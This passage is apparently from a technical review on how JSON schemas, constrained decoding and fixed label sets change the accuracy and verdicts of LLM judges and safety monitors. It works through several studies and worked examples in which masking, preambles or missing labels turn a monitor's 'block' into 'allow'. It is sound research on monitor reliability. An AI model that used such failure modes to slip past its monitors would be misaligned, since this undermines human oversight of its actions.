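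When Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama 3.3 70B, a structured prompt beat a "free-form" one by 4.8 to 6.5 points, depending on task difficulty. When QwQ-32B judged plans by the much smaller SmolLM3 3B, the advantage shrank to 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, and the free-form prompt led by 0.8 points on hard ones. Verma and colleagues conclude that the prompt format's effect depends on the judge and on the model it is judging.

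These figures compare two sets of scoring guidance rather than JSON with free text, because both prompts asked for a JSON object with the same four scores and a one-sentence justification for each. Within each pairing, the judge, the plans and the correct answers shown to the judge stayed the same, while the guidance changed. The structured prompt defined each score, allowed only 0, 0.5 or 1, and told the judge to give full marks unless it found a clear structural fault and to treat the scoring program as the ground truth. The free-form prompt had none of this and accepted any number between 0 and 1. A judge is likely to agree more with a program after being told how that program scores, so the result mainly shows the effect of rubrics (written scoring rules) and provides almost no evidence on whether JSON changes a verdict.

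Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, compared JSON with free text in a study of whether emotional appeals sway models that must apply fixed rules. In one case, a loan applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680, so the right decision is to deny the loan, however moving the applicant's story is. Eight models decided nine such cases about grade appeals, loans and medical triage. Each case came once with an emotional story and once with a neutral passage of similar length.

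In the format test, the models either filled in a JSON object or received the instruction "Explain your reasoning and state your decision". With 20 repetitions of each combination, this made 5,760 runs. Chun and Elkins report a "schema effect" of −0.2%, which is easy to misread. For each format, they first measured how far the emotional story shifted the approval rate, and then they subtracted one shift from the other:

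$$\text{schema effect} = \left(p^{\text{free}}_{\text{emotional}} - p^{\text{free}}_{\text{neutral}}\right) - \left(p^{\text{JSON}}_{\text{emotional}} - p^{\text{JSON}}_{\text{neutral}}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases that the models approved. The shift was −0.8 points in free text and −0.5 points in JSON, and the difference, calculated from unrounded values, is −0.2. If JSON had raised approval by ten points for both kinds of story, the two shifts would be equal and the schema effect would be zero, even though the format had changed many decisions. So the test shows that JSON made little difference to how far irrelevant appeals swayed the models on average, but it doesn't show whether JSON changed the decisions themselves.

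The formats in the test also differed in order, since the JSON template put the decision first while the free-text instruction mentioned the reasoning first. Most of the cases were clear-cut, and the four strongest models agreed 99.7% of the time in the main experiment, so there was little room for format to change the decisions. Even the narrower finding is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for each shift ran from about −4 to +3 points.

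In this experiment, the parser extracted a decision from every free-text answer but from only 96% of the JSON answers. It may have misread some of the free-text answers, because for 19.5% of them it took the first match it found, a rule that would have misread the branch monitor's answer. In a separate test, shortening the schema from four fields to two reduced the share of answers that did not follow the required protocol from 5.6% to 2.1%.

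### The cost of unreadable verdicts

*Pinned and Still Unstable* bases its case for enforced schemas on a pilot that used free text. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers and gave its verdict as "A", "B" or "tie" at the end of a written explanation, and about 24% of its verdicts were unreadable. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no such failures with the same prompt. The main experiment enforced a schema with the explanation first and the verdict second, and at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were valid.

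Missing verdicts are a particular problem in a study of how often a judge's verdict changes between runs, because two runs can be compared only if both produced a verdict. One of the 80 items in the pilot dropped out of one comparison because none of its ten runs could be parsed. If failures were more common on difficult items, the judge would appear more stable than it is, but the pilot's failures did not cluster on any identifiable group of prompts.

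The 24% figure probably overstates how often free-text judgments usually fail. The failures occurred when the judge's output exceeded a 4,096-token limit, which cut off the verdict at the end. *Pinned and Still Unstable* attributes the overruns to a fault in which the model repeats itself until something stops it, triggered by giving the judge only the minimum reasoning budget. A normal budget would probably have prevented most of these failures. The main experiment also used far more prompts and answers than the pilot, so the two failure rates are not a matched comparison.

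The schema apparently changed what the judge wrote as well as how the software read it. A model that repeats itself inside a JSON field should still hit the token limit and leave the object unfinished, but this almost never happened. If the schema changed the explanation, it may have changed some verdicts too.

Unreadable verdicts can reduce the number of correct verdicts more than a moderate loss of accuracy would. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time in free text, but 24% of its verdicts are unreadable, regardless of whether they are right. Without retries, the software gets a correct verdict on 0.76 × 0.90, or about 68%, of the items. If enforcing a format made every verdict readable but lowered accuracy to 70%, the software would get slightly more correct verdicts. But it would also get a wrong verdict on 30% of the items, compared with about 8% in free text.

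## Whether the loss comes from the request or from the decoder

A developer who wants JSON from a monitor usually asks for it in the prompt and also enforces it with constrained decoding. Either step could lower accuracy. If masking does the damage, a better decoder could undo it, but if the request does, the loss will remain when nothing is enforced. The format tax under enforcement is the sum of the two losses:

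$$A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{enforced}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{requested}})}_{\text{loss from the request}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{requested}} - A_{\text{enforced}})}_{\text{loss from the decoder}}$$

Each $A$ is the model's accuracy on the same questions. Two research groups have measured both terms, and they disagree about which is larger.

### The case against the request

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models that outsiders can use only through their makers' services. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each (GPQA Diamond) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), and there were also 500 writing assignments. The models answered in free text or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, a typesetting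 language for scientific documents.

The prompts that requested a format included a formal description of it, two worked examples, or both. Lee and colleagues ran each prompt with and without constrained decoding, so the two runs differed only in the mask. They gave credit for a right answer even when its format was broken, because they wanted to measure reasoning rather than compliance. On the maths problems, a rule-based scorer missed some right answers inside unusual markup. Replacing it with a model that checked whether two answers were equivalent cut the average measured maths loss from 10.1 points to 6.6.

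The study tested 72 combinations of open model, reasoning task and format, and found a statistically significant loss of accuracy in 39. In 36 of those, the loss was already present when the prompt only requested the format. In the other 3, it appeared only when the decoder enforced the format. On average, the request changed accuracy by −3.9 points and enforcement by a further −1.6. Accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with the request alone and 55.7% with enforcement, although enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Richer prompts did not close the gap with free text either.

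The results on writing assignments support the same conclusion. When the prompt asked for LaTeX but nothing enforced it, Qwen3 32B's quality score fell from 56.7 to 49.9. To test whether the markup itself had lowered the score, the researchers removed it and had the judge score the remaining prose, which scored slightly lower still.

Other work also finds effects without any masking. The large losses that Fan measured came from format requests alone, and *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* reports that requesting structured output is enough to change which of several valid answers a model gives.

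### Shorter answers and changed answers

Average accuracy does not show how many individual answers change. Of the questions that a model got right in free text, it got 24.1% wrong when the format was requested and 25.9% wrong when the format was also enforced. These rates count only changes from right to wrong. The 24.1% rate alone would lower accuracy by about 15 points, but the net loss was only about 4, so wrong answers that became right must have offset roughly 11 points.

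Many of these flips may have nothing to do with format. The models answered each question once per condition, with random sampling, and some answers would have changed if the same free-text prompt had run twice. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found such variation in judges' verdicts between identical runs. Without a repeat of the free-text condition, we can't tell how much of the 24.1% the format caused. Comparing the two rates is more informative because both include the same kind of noise, and their similarity suggests that masking added few flips.

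Lee and colleagues also compared the lengths of about 110,000 pairs of answers. The formatted answer was shorter in 71% of the pairs, and the median change was 162 fewer tokens. Flips were rarest when the length barely changed, and the flip rate exceeded 40% when the format shortened or lengthened the answer most. The flip rate followed this U shape both with and without the mask.

Their explanation is that a format request leads the model to cut its visible working short. Fan offers some support. Of 81 maths problems that models solved in free text but got wrong in the long JSON structure, 30 failed because the model left out part of its reasoning. But lost working cannot explain why flips also rose when the formatted answer was much longer. Difficult questions may produce both unusual lengths and unstable answers, in which case the unusual lengths would partly reflect difficulty rather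 than cause the flips.

### Newer closed models

Of the four closed models, only GPT-5 nano, the oldest, lost points on average when the prompt requested a format, dropping by 5.2. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points. GPT-5.4 nano's score on the logic puzzles rose by 13.5 points with JSON, apparently because the template made it work through the clues more reliably.

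GPT-5.4 nano is also the clearest case of a decoder causing the loss. On the maths problems, requesting XML or LaTeX lowered its score by less than 3 points. Enforcing XML lowered it by 59.4 points and enforcing LaTeX by 28.7, while enforcing JSON did no harm. Its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same prompt and XML enforced, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model's structured output mainly on JSON.

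A person would notice such a placeholder. But a monitor whose verdict field permits only "allow" or "block" could not write a placeholder there, so the same failure would produce a normal-looking verdict with no reasoning behind it.

The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to contradict the large loss Fan found. The schema and the length limit probably explain the difference, since Lee and colleagues used simpler schemas and allowed four times as many tokens. In Fan's own tests, Haiku scored 90.3% with a single reasoning field and an answer field, against 86.0% in free text.

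*Prove What You Can* (2026) tested five recent models, most of them small or fast versions, on whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Long structured answers with room for reasoning before each decision scored within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points above it on the others. The ordinary answers also had a format, with only two fields, so the result shows that a longer schema did no harm but leaves open whether using any schema lowers scores.

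### The case against the decoder

Reddy and colleagues ran almost the same comparison on MATH-500 and reached the opposite conclusion. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three of their models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, and of three that Lee and colleagues tested on the same problems.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 84.4 | 77.6 | 71.7 |
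| Qwen3 8B | 84.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4 | 55.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 |

Across the six models that Reddy and colleagues tested, asking for the format lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and enforcing it in the decoder lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points. They attribute the loss to the projection tax. In their samples, the probability that the model assigned to permitted tokens had a correlation of 0.71 with correctness.

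They also report that a tighter schema did more damage. Requiring the GSM8K answer to be an integer instead of any string lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.4 points and a 3-billion-parameter model's by 18.6. The larger figure is doubtful because its starting score, 81.58%, is listed in the main results as the 7-billion-parameter model's. The 3-billion-parameter model's score there is 73.24%, and from that score the drop would be about 10 points.

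Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. The average decoder loss of 1.6 points in *The Format Tax* covers four formats and three kinds of reasoning. For maths in JSON alone, the paper's six open models lost an average of 6.6 points when asked for JSON and another 4.3 when the decoder enforced it. The combined loss is still far below the losses that Reddy and colleagues found, and most of it still comes from the request.

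The measured loss also depends on how answers are scored. The scores with enforcement in Reddy and colleagues' comparison are identical to those in their main results, which count an answer only if it is both correct and in valid JSON. By that stricter standard, prompting for the format beat enforcing it by at most 0.4 points in any of the six models, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% when only prompted and 47.6% under enforcement. Compared with prompting, enforcement therefore appears to lower accuracy if right answers in broken JSON are accepted, but makes almost no difference if a parser rejects them.

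In the matched experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, masking did no harm when the prompt was unchanged, which suggests that the loss comes from the request rather than the decoder. Their theorem does not settle the question, because it holds the reasoning fixed, and the distortion that Reddy and colleagues describe could act by changing the reasoning.

In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) objects to how both sides measure the decoder's share of the loss. A grammar determines where the output ends as well as which tokens it may contain, so comparing enforced with unenforced output mixes two effects. Lee separated them in an experiment with a router, a model that picks a tool for a user's request or declines when none fits. Three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters handled 200 requests that matched one of ten tools and 200 that matched none, in English and in Korean.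 With the same prompt throughout, the models wrote freely for up to 256 tokens, had to stop after one line, or had to stop after one line and choose from the ten tool names and "None".

When the smallest model should have declined a Korean request, stopping early lowered its accuracy by 20.0 points and the mask raised it by 19.5. The usual comparison would have shown only the net change of −0.5 points, which looks harmless. Stopping and masking together significantly reduced correct refusals in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 points, and increased them in none, but they improved the choice of tool in all six. The mask turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals, but 545 of those had previously contained no readable answer.

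This objection probably matters less for *The Format Tax*, whose formats gave the model a reasoning section of any length, than for a monitor that must answer in one word. Declining to call a tool is more like giving a verdict than solving an equation is, and on that task enforcement caused a loss of far more than 1.6 points.

### Letting the model finish first

Letting the model finish its reasoning before the format applies should help whether the loss comes from the request or from the decoder. Researchers have tested four ways of doing this.

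The simplest is the two-call method. In the version Lee and colleagues tested, the second call contained the original task, the first answer and the format instructions. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations in *The Format Tax* and worsened 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. But Qwen3 8B still scored 36.3 points below its free-text score on the logic puzzles when the second prompt described LaTeX formally but gave no examples.

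Some gains were suspiciously large. For example, Qwen3 8B scored about 7 points higher on the science questions after reformatting than it had in free text. Reformatting may have made some unreadable answers readable, but the second call also included the question, so the model may have produced a new answer. A developer who wants the second call only to copy a monitor's verdict should therefore leave the transcript out of that call.

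Thinking needs only one call, in which the prompt requests the format from the start but the model first writes a reasoning trace that does not have to follow it. This significantly improved 43 of the 72 combinations, by 9.2 points on average, and worsened 11, of which 8 involved logic puzzles. It did not close the gap on the writing assignments. These figures do not isolate the effect of thinking on the format tax, because thinking also changes free-text answers. It raised Qwen3 32B's free-text maths score from 84.4% to 93.7% but lowered OLMo 3 7B's score on the puzzles from 69.3% to 51.7%. When the free-text answers also followed thinking, which is the fairer comparison, requiring a format lowered no open model's score by more than about 3 points on any of the three reasoning tasks.

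Lee and colleagues also checked whether the format had affected the reasoning itself. At most about 3% of the sentences in the reasoning traces contained words about format, and trace length depended mostly on the question.

Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding, a version of the two-call method with a mask in the second step:

1. A model writes an unconstrained draft.
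2. The same model, or a smaller one, receives the question and the draft and writes the final object under the mask.
3. If there are several drafts, the software converts each one and keeps the result whose permitted tokens had the highest probability overall.

The draft should make the required tokens more probable. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it raised the average probability on permitted tokens from 0.46 to 0.82. Across six models and four tasks, average accuracy rose from 32.9% with ordinary constrained decoding to 43.5% with the draft. On MATH-500, though, some of the gain came from having more tokens to work with. When both methods had the same total number of tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain shrank from 23.2 points to 3.4, while the 1-billion-parameter model kept most of its gain.

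In the four models the researchers checked, the conversion also produced a correct final output from only 73% to 84% of the correct drafts, and from at most 3.3% of the wrong ones. A one-word verdict should be easier to copy than a mathematical expression, but if a monitor's conversion step lost a fifth of its correct "block" verdicts, that loss would be larger than most of the format losses reported here.

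The two groups again disagree about thinking. Reddy and colleagues let a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model think freely and then masked only its answer. Its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 51.2%, but stayed at 62.6% when a draft was followed by masked conversion. The test covered only one small model, and a different model did the conversion, so it is weak evidence against the broader results for thinking.

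The fourth remedy is the trigger token. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested different triggers. When the model writes a trigger, the software discards it and applies the mask until the model has written a complete object. The best trigger was the token that normally ends a model's answer, because the model has finished reasoning by then. The object adds only 5 to 20 tokens.

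Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% on GSM8K with this method and 66.2% in ordinary prose. The reasoning was the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from reading the answer more reliably. On a task of tracking objects through swaps, the method scored 39.2%, compared with 27.0% when a second model converted the prose.

A poorly chosen trigger can cut reasoning short. When an opening brace also counted as a trigger, accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than 30% because braces appeared in the middle of the working. The effect on classification tasks was small, but a monitor that quotes code would often write braces and could be forced into a verdict halfway through its review. The method also needs direct control over the decoder, which, as *Prove What You Can* points out, hosted services do not provide. Developers who rely on closed models are left with thinking or a second call.

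### Cheap monitors and frontier monitors

Small open models are attractive as monitors because they can check every action at low cost, but they are also the most likely to lose accuracy. Turning off enforcement would probably not recover most of the lost accuracy, and it would bring back malformed output. Letting the model reason first is more promising, though a second call roughly doubles the tokens and delays every action that waits for a verdict. If a monitor is cheap because it answers without reasoning, any of these remedies would make it more expensive.

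For frontier models, the average loss may be close to zero but may be larger on the hardest cases. In an exploratory analysis that pooled two sets of very hard questions, Fan found that JSON lowered Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 4.5 points (p = 0.024). With extended thinking, the gap on the competition problems narrowed from 5.3 points to 2.3. The collapse of GPT-5.4 nano is a separate risk, because a developer could trigger it by replacing a model with its successor, even if the prompt and schema stay the same.

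None of these tasks is monitoring. In *The Format Tax*, format had a significant effect in 41 of 48 comparisons on the maths problems but in only 7 of 48 on the science questions. On the science questions the model chose one of four options, as a monitor chooses between verdicts, but that test was also smaller, so it would have missed more real effects. In Fan's tests, a long JSON structure raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on multiple-choice law questions by 15 points and lowered it on physics questions by 13. Fan suggests that the structure helped the model weigh the legal options one by one but hindered long derivations. Checking a single command against a written policy resembles the law questions, while working out the combined effect of a long series of commands is more like the physics questions.

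## How masking and fixed label sets move a verdict

When the prompt stays the same, constrained decoding lowers most models' accuracy only slightly on average. But a developer can't tell from an average whether the mask will turn a particular "block" into an "allow". A theorem by Nguyen and colleagues is sound, but it gives only a limited guarantee against this change when "block" is the correct answer, because it counts an answer that the software can't parse as wrong. The choice of labels can also change a verdict, with or without a mask.

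### What the theorem guarantees

Hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and let $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ be the tokens of the correct answer. Without a mask, the probability $P(y)$ that the model writes this answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by $Z_t$, the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$. If the schema permits the correct answer, its probability under the mask is

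$$P_C(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(y_t)}{Z_t} = \frac{P(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(y)$$

Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so dividing by their product can't lower the probability. The probability stays the same if the mask removes nothing the model might have written along the way, and rises otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues define expected accuracy as the probability of the correct answer, so masking can't lower accuracy in their sense. This guarantee fails if the schema leaves out the correct answer, for example when the correct verdict is "escalate" but the schema permits only "allow" and "block".

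The algebra also holds when the constrained text includes the reasoning. Masking never lowers the probability of a complete, valid output, so the total probability of the correct outputs can't fall as long as the mask permits every output the scorer would accept.

That condition helps explain some of the losses in earlier experiments. In Ray's calendar test, enforcing the schema nearly halved accuracy, even though every object was valid without enforcement. If the mask had permitted everything Ray's checker accepted, and nothing else had changed, a drop of that size would have been almost impossible. The mask was probably stricter than the checker, perhaps because it fixed the spacing or field order, or else something besides the mask changed too.

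### A verdict behind a preamble

Suppose a monitor has to answer "allow" or "block" with no rationale, and each word is a single token. Without a mask, it answers "allow" directly with probability 0.30 and "block" with probability 0.20. The other half of the time, it begins with "The", as in "The command would delete other people's work, so block it". In 90% of those answers, it concludes that the command should be blocked, and in the other 10% that it should be allowed.

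| | Verdict a person would read, no mask | Verdict a strict parser would read, no mask | Verdict with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| block | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| unreadable | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Without the mask, the monitor's answer is "block" 65% of the time (0.20 plus 90% of 0.50). The mask removes "The" and divides the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.50, so the monitor outputs "allow" 60% of the time.

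If "block" is correct, the theorem still holds. A strict parser finds a correct verdict in 20% of the free answers and 40% of the masked ones, so masking doubles scored accuracy. But when the answers are read in full, accuracy falls from 65% without the mask to 40% with it. Nguyen and colleagues state the scoring rule openly. The rule suits software that would discard an unreadable answer anyway, but it is less suitable for deciding whether the mask preserved the model's judgment.

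The size of the shift depends on two things. Let $q$ be the probability of a preamble, $r$ the share of answers with a preamble that conclude "block", and $m$ the share of "block" among the direct answers. The probability of reading "block" in a free answer is $(1-q)m + qr$, and under the mask it is $m$, so the mask lowers it by

$$q\,(r - m)$$

In the example this is 0.50 × (0.90 − 0.40), or 0.25. The mask does no harm if preambles are rare, or if answers with a preamble reach the same conclusions as direct ones. It would help if the direct answers were more accurate. If "allow" were the correct verdict in the example, the masked monitor would be right 60% of the time instead of 35%. There is some reason to expect harm, though, because writing a sentence before the verdict gives a model more room to reason than answering immediately.

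### How often the mask changes a classification

Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared masked and free answers on tasks that resemble monitoring more than maths problems do. Eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters sorted texts into categories, with 3 to 151 categories per task. In the FEVER dataset, the models judged whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In SST-5, they rated the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. The models answered without writing out reasoning, and the software always took the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the differences between masked and free answers.

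For nine of the models (the averages leave out the two smallest Llama models), accuracy was 72.4% with free answers and 72.3% with masked ones when the answer was a plain label. With JSON, it was 72.3% and 71.5%. But Cook and Song also counted how many individual answers the constraint corrected and how many it spoiled. These are some of their results, as a percentage of all items:

| Model and dataset | Plain label: corrected | Plain label: spoiled | JSON: corrected | JSON: spoiled |
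|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, FEVER | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, FEVER | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 7.62 |
| Qwen3 14B, SST-5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.47 | 8.91 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, SST-5 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 3.98 | 6.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, FEVER | 1.13 | 0.19 | 32.25 | 35.92 |

With plain labels, the mask changed almost nothing for most models because they already wrote permitted labels. With JSON output, Qwen3 14B lost only 1.4 points on the film reviews, but 16.4% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That figure understates the flip rate because it excludes changes from one wrong label to another.

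The spoiled answers don't contradict the theorem, because the scorer searched the free text for a label and so accepted answers that the mask blocked, such as those that began with "Answer:" or used bullet points. In the JSON condition, the software also wrote the opening of the object and left only the label to the model. It copied the opening from the same model's sample outputs, but this still skipped anything the model would normally have written first. That may be why JSON changed so many more answers than plain labels did. The experiment used one prompt for each method and dataset, so the size of the effect could differ with other wording.

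### Reading the verdict at the wrong position

Some software skips generation and compares the probabilities of the labels at the position where the verdict should appear. This saves time, but the preamble problem returns if the model would have written other text before its verdict.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Unread or Unenforced?* with a guard, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. The guard writes two line breaks before its verdict, so when they compared the two labels at the first position, they measured a block rate of zero, even though the guard blocks almost everything. They now report the two labels' combined probability at the position they read, and treat a total far from 1 as a fault in the reading. In the preamble example that total was 0.50, which would have been a warning.

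The problem extends beyond guards. Cook and Song cite a 2024 paper by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, which reports that first-token probabilities do not match the written answers of models trained to follow instructions.

### Masking each token or conditioning on the whole output

Masking can also distort the choice between two permitted labels if one of them starts the same way as a label the schema leaves out.

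The natural target for a constrained decoder is the model's own distribution, restricted to valid outputs. This is called conditioning on validity. If the valid outputs have a total probability $P(\text{valid})$, each of them should end up with

$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y)}{P(\text{valid})}$$

Conditioning the model on producing a valid output divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, so the odds between any two of them don't change. Masking instead divides each output's probability by its own product $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T$, where $Z_t$ is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens at step $t$. An output whose required tokens were improbable therefore gets a larger boost than one the model was likely to complete anyway.

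In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that masking can greatly distort a model's output. They asked the model Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The mask permitted either first digit, and the model was about equally likely to choose 0 or 1. But after an initial 0, the mask forced the model to complete 00000, a string it would almost never have written without the mask.

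To condition on a valid output while generating from left to right, the decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without constraints after that token, would produce a valid output. Park and colleagues call this chance the expected future grammaticality. Masking replaces it with 1 if any valid continuation exists, however improbable, and with 0 otherwise. The exact chance usually can't be computed because that would require adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation.

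### A missing label with a familiar beginning

The same thing can happen with verdicts. Suppose the schema permits "allow" and "needs_review", but the model's most probable answer is "needs_blocking", which the developer left out. The model writes "allow" as one token and each of the other two labels as "needs" followed by a second token.

| Label | Without a mask | Masking each token | Conditioning on the whole label |
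|---|---|---|---|
| allow | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| needs_review | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| needs_blocking (not in the schema) | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |

The first token is "needs" with probability 0.60 and "allow" with probability 0.40. The mask permits both, so these probabilities don't change. After "needs", the mask permits only "_review", whose probability rises from 0.10 to 1. The label "needs_review" therefore gets the full 0.60, including the probability that had gone to "needs_blocking". Conditioning on the whole label instead divides the original probabilities of "allow" (0.40) and "needs_review" (0.06) by their sum, 0.46, which gives "allow" 0.87.

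The numbers come from an example in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025). In that example, a customer wants soccer shoes, which the shop doesn't stock, and the masked model recommends soccer gloves instead of used soccer shoes.

Conditioning clearly gives the better answer in the shop example, but the worse one for the monitor. The model would have blocked the command more often than not, yet conditioning lets it through 87% of the time. Masking sends most cases to review, but only because of how the labels are spelled. If the model's preferred label had been "block" instead of "needs_blocking", the mask would have removed it at the first token, and "allow" would again have had a probability of 0.87. Neither method can recover a verdict that the schema doesn't contain, so the developer's remedy is to add the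 missing label.

Conditioning wouldn't help with the preamble example either. The only valid outputs there are the single tokens "allow" and "block", so both methods give "allow" a probability of 0.60. For a schema with just those two verdicts, the methods can differ only if the choice of label affects how likely the model is to finish the object correctly, which seems a minor concern.

### How large the bias can be

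Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distortion. Let $p_b$ be the total probability that the model gives to invalid outputs, $Q$ the correctly conditioned distribution and $P_C$ the one that masking produces. For any value of $p_b$, there is some model and some set of permitted outputs for which

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_C) \ge \Omega\!\left(\ln \frac{1}{1 - p_b}\right)$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means the distortion is at least a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. This bound grows without limit as $p_b$ approaches 1, so the distortion can be severe when the model would rarely have produced a valid output.

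The theorem establishes only that a bad case exists for each value of $p_b$, not that the bias is "universal, regardless of language models and tasks", as Ye and colleagues interpret it. In the label example, $p_b$ is 0.54 whether the missing label is "needs_blocking" or "block", but the divergence is about 0.48 for the first and zero for the second.

In their correction, the software draws an output under the mask, multiplies the values of $Z_t$ along the way, and accepts the output with a probability equal to that product. If it rejects the output, it draws again. In the label example, it draws "needs_review" 60% of the time but accepts it one time in ten, and it draws "allow" 40% of the time and always accepts it. The chances of drawing and accepting each label are therefore 0.06 and 0.40, which match the model's original odds. If the software rejects every draw up to a set limit, it draws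 a new batch and picks one output with a probability proportional to its product.

The correction improved results on tasks with millions of permitted outputs. When two models chose which of about six million Wikipedia pages an ambiguous name referred to, allowing up to four draws raised the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.768 to 0.800 for one model and from 0.776 to 0.789 for the other. On a task of finding entities relevant to a query, the relevance score rose from 0.600 to 0.735. With a limit of one draw, the researchers' own software should have matched ordinary masking's 0.600, but it scored 0.640, so part of the gain had a cause other than removing the bias.

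A monitor's schema is a much easier case than Wikipedia titles. Those titles run to about eight tokens and many share their first words, so a model can easily begin one that has no good completion. A model choosing among a few short verdicts has little chance of making that mistake.

### Correcting the bias in practice

Discarding invalid outputs and starting again also gives the correct distribution, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that it is inefficient. Park and colleagues' method starts as ordinary masking. After each sample, it lowers the weight of beginnings that turn out to lead mostly to invalid text, and it approaches the correct distribution over many samples. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), this method slows down when the model can produce invalid text in many different ways, because it has to discover each one.

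*TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) describes two alternatives. One keeps a group of partial outputs and repeatedly resamples from them, which uses more memory but suits parallel hardware. The other writes a complete output and then keeps revising it. *AdapTrack* (2025) backtracks over earlier tokens depending on how much probability the constraint has removed.

A monitor with three verdicts doesn't need masking if its software can access the token probabilities. The software can compute the probability of each complete label and divide it by the total for all the labels. Cook and Song did this for as many as 151 labels and compared it with a method that, like masking, rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens at every step. With plain labels, both methods reached 72.3% accuracy.

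In JSON, scoring whole labels did slightly worse on average, at 71.3% against 71.5%, and Gemma 4 E4B fell from 71.5% to 69.6%. The score returned to 71.5% when the researchers ignored every position that allowed only one token. So the loss seems to come from labels that the model would otherwise have chosen, but whose required spelling or punctuation had a low probability. Conditioning in general has this weakness, because a model that would normally write "needs review" may give "needs_review" a low probability even when that is its verdict.

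Developers can avoid labels with shared beginnings by having the model answer with a letter for each label, so that every verdict is a single token. But this lowered average accuracy from 72.3% to 66.7% with plain answers and from 71.5% to 68.3% in JSON. Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model in the comparison, lost less than a percentage point. For smaller monitors, switching to letters would probably do more harm than the bias it removes.

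### What happens when an option disappears

When the mask removed "escalate" from the branch monitor's options, the odds between "block" and "allow" stayed the same. Those odds could change if the developer also deleted "escalate" from the prompt and ran the monitor again, because the model reads the list of options before deciding. Choice theorists use the term independence of irrelevant alternatives for the property that removing one option leaves the odds between the others unchanged, and a model need not have it.

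*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) tested the property on Laya, a small network that reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. The tests started with short lists and added options while keeping the earlier ones. Each doubling of the list multiplied the odds of the correct option over a given wrong one by between 1.3 and 7.9 (a rise of 0.24 to 2.07 in log odds). Overall accuracy still fell, because there were more wrong options.

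If monitors behave in the same way, deleting "escalate" from the schema alone is a different change from deleting it from both the schema and the prompt, and either could alter the balance between "allow" and "block". The evidence is limited to one family of small networks, tested on synthetic text that a language model had labelled. Khan and colleagues also cite a larger test by Rajput and colleagues, who made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial classification model, and found that every added option shifted the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival. Removing labels from the schema but leaving them in the prompt has its own drawback, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they tested substitute labels on film reviews.

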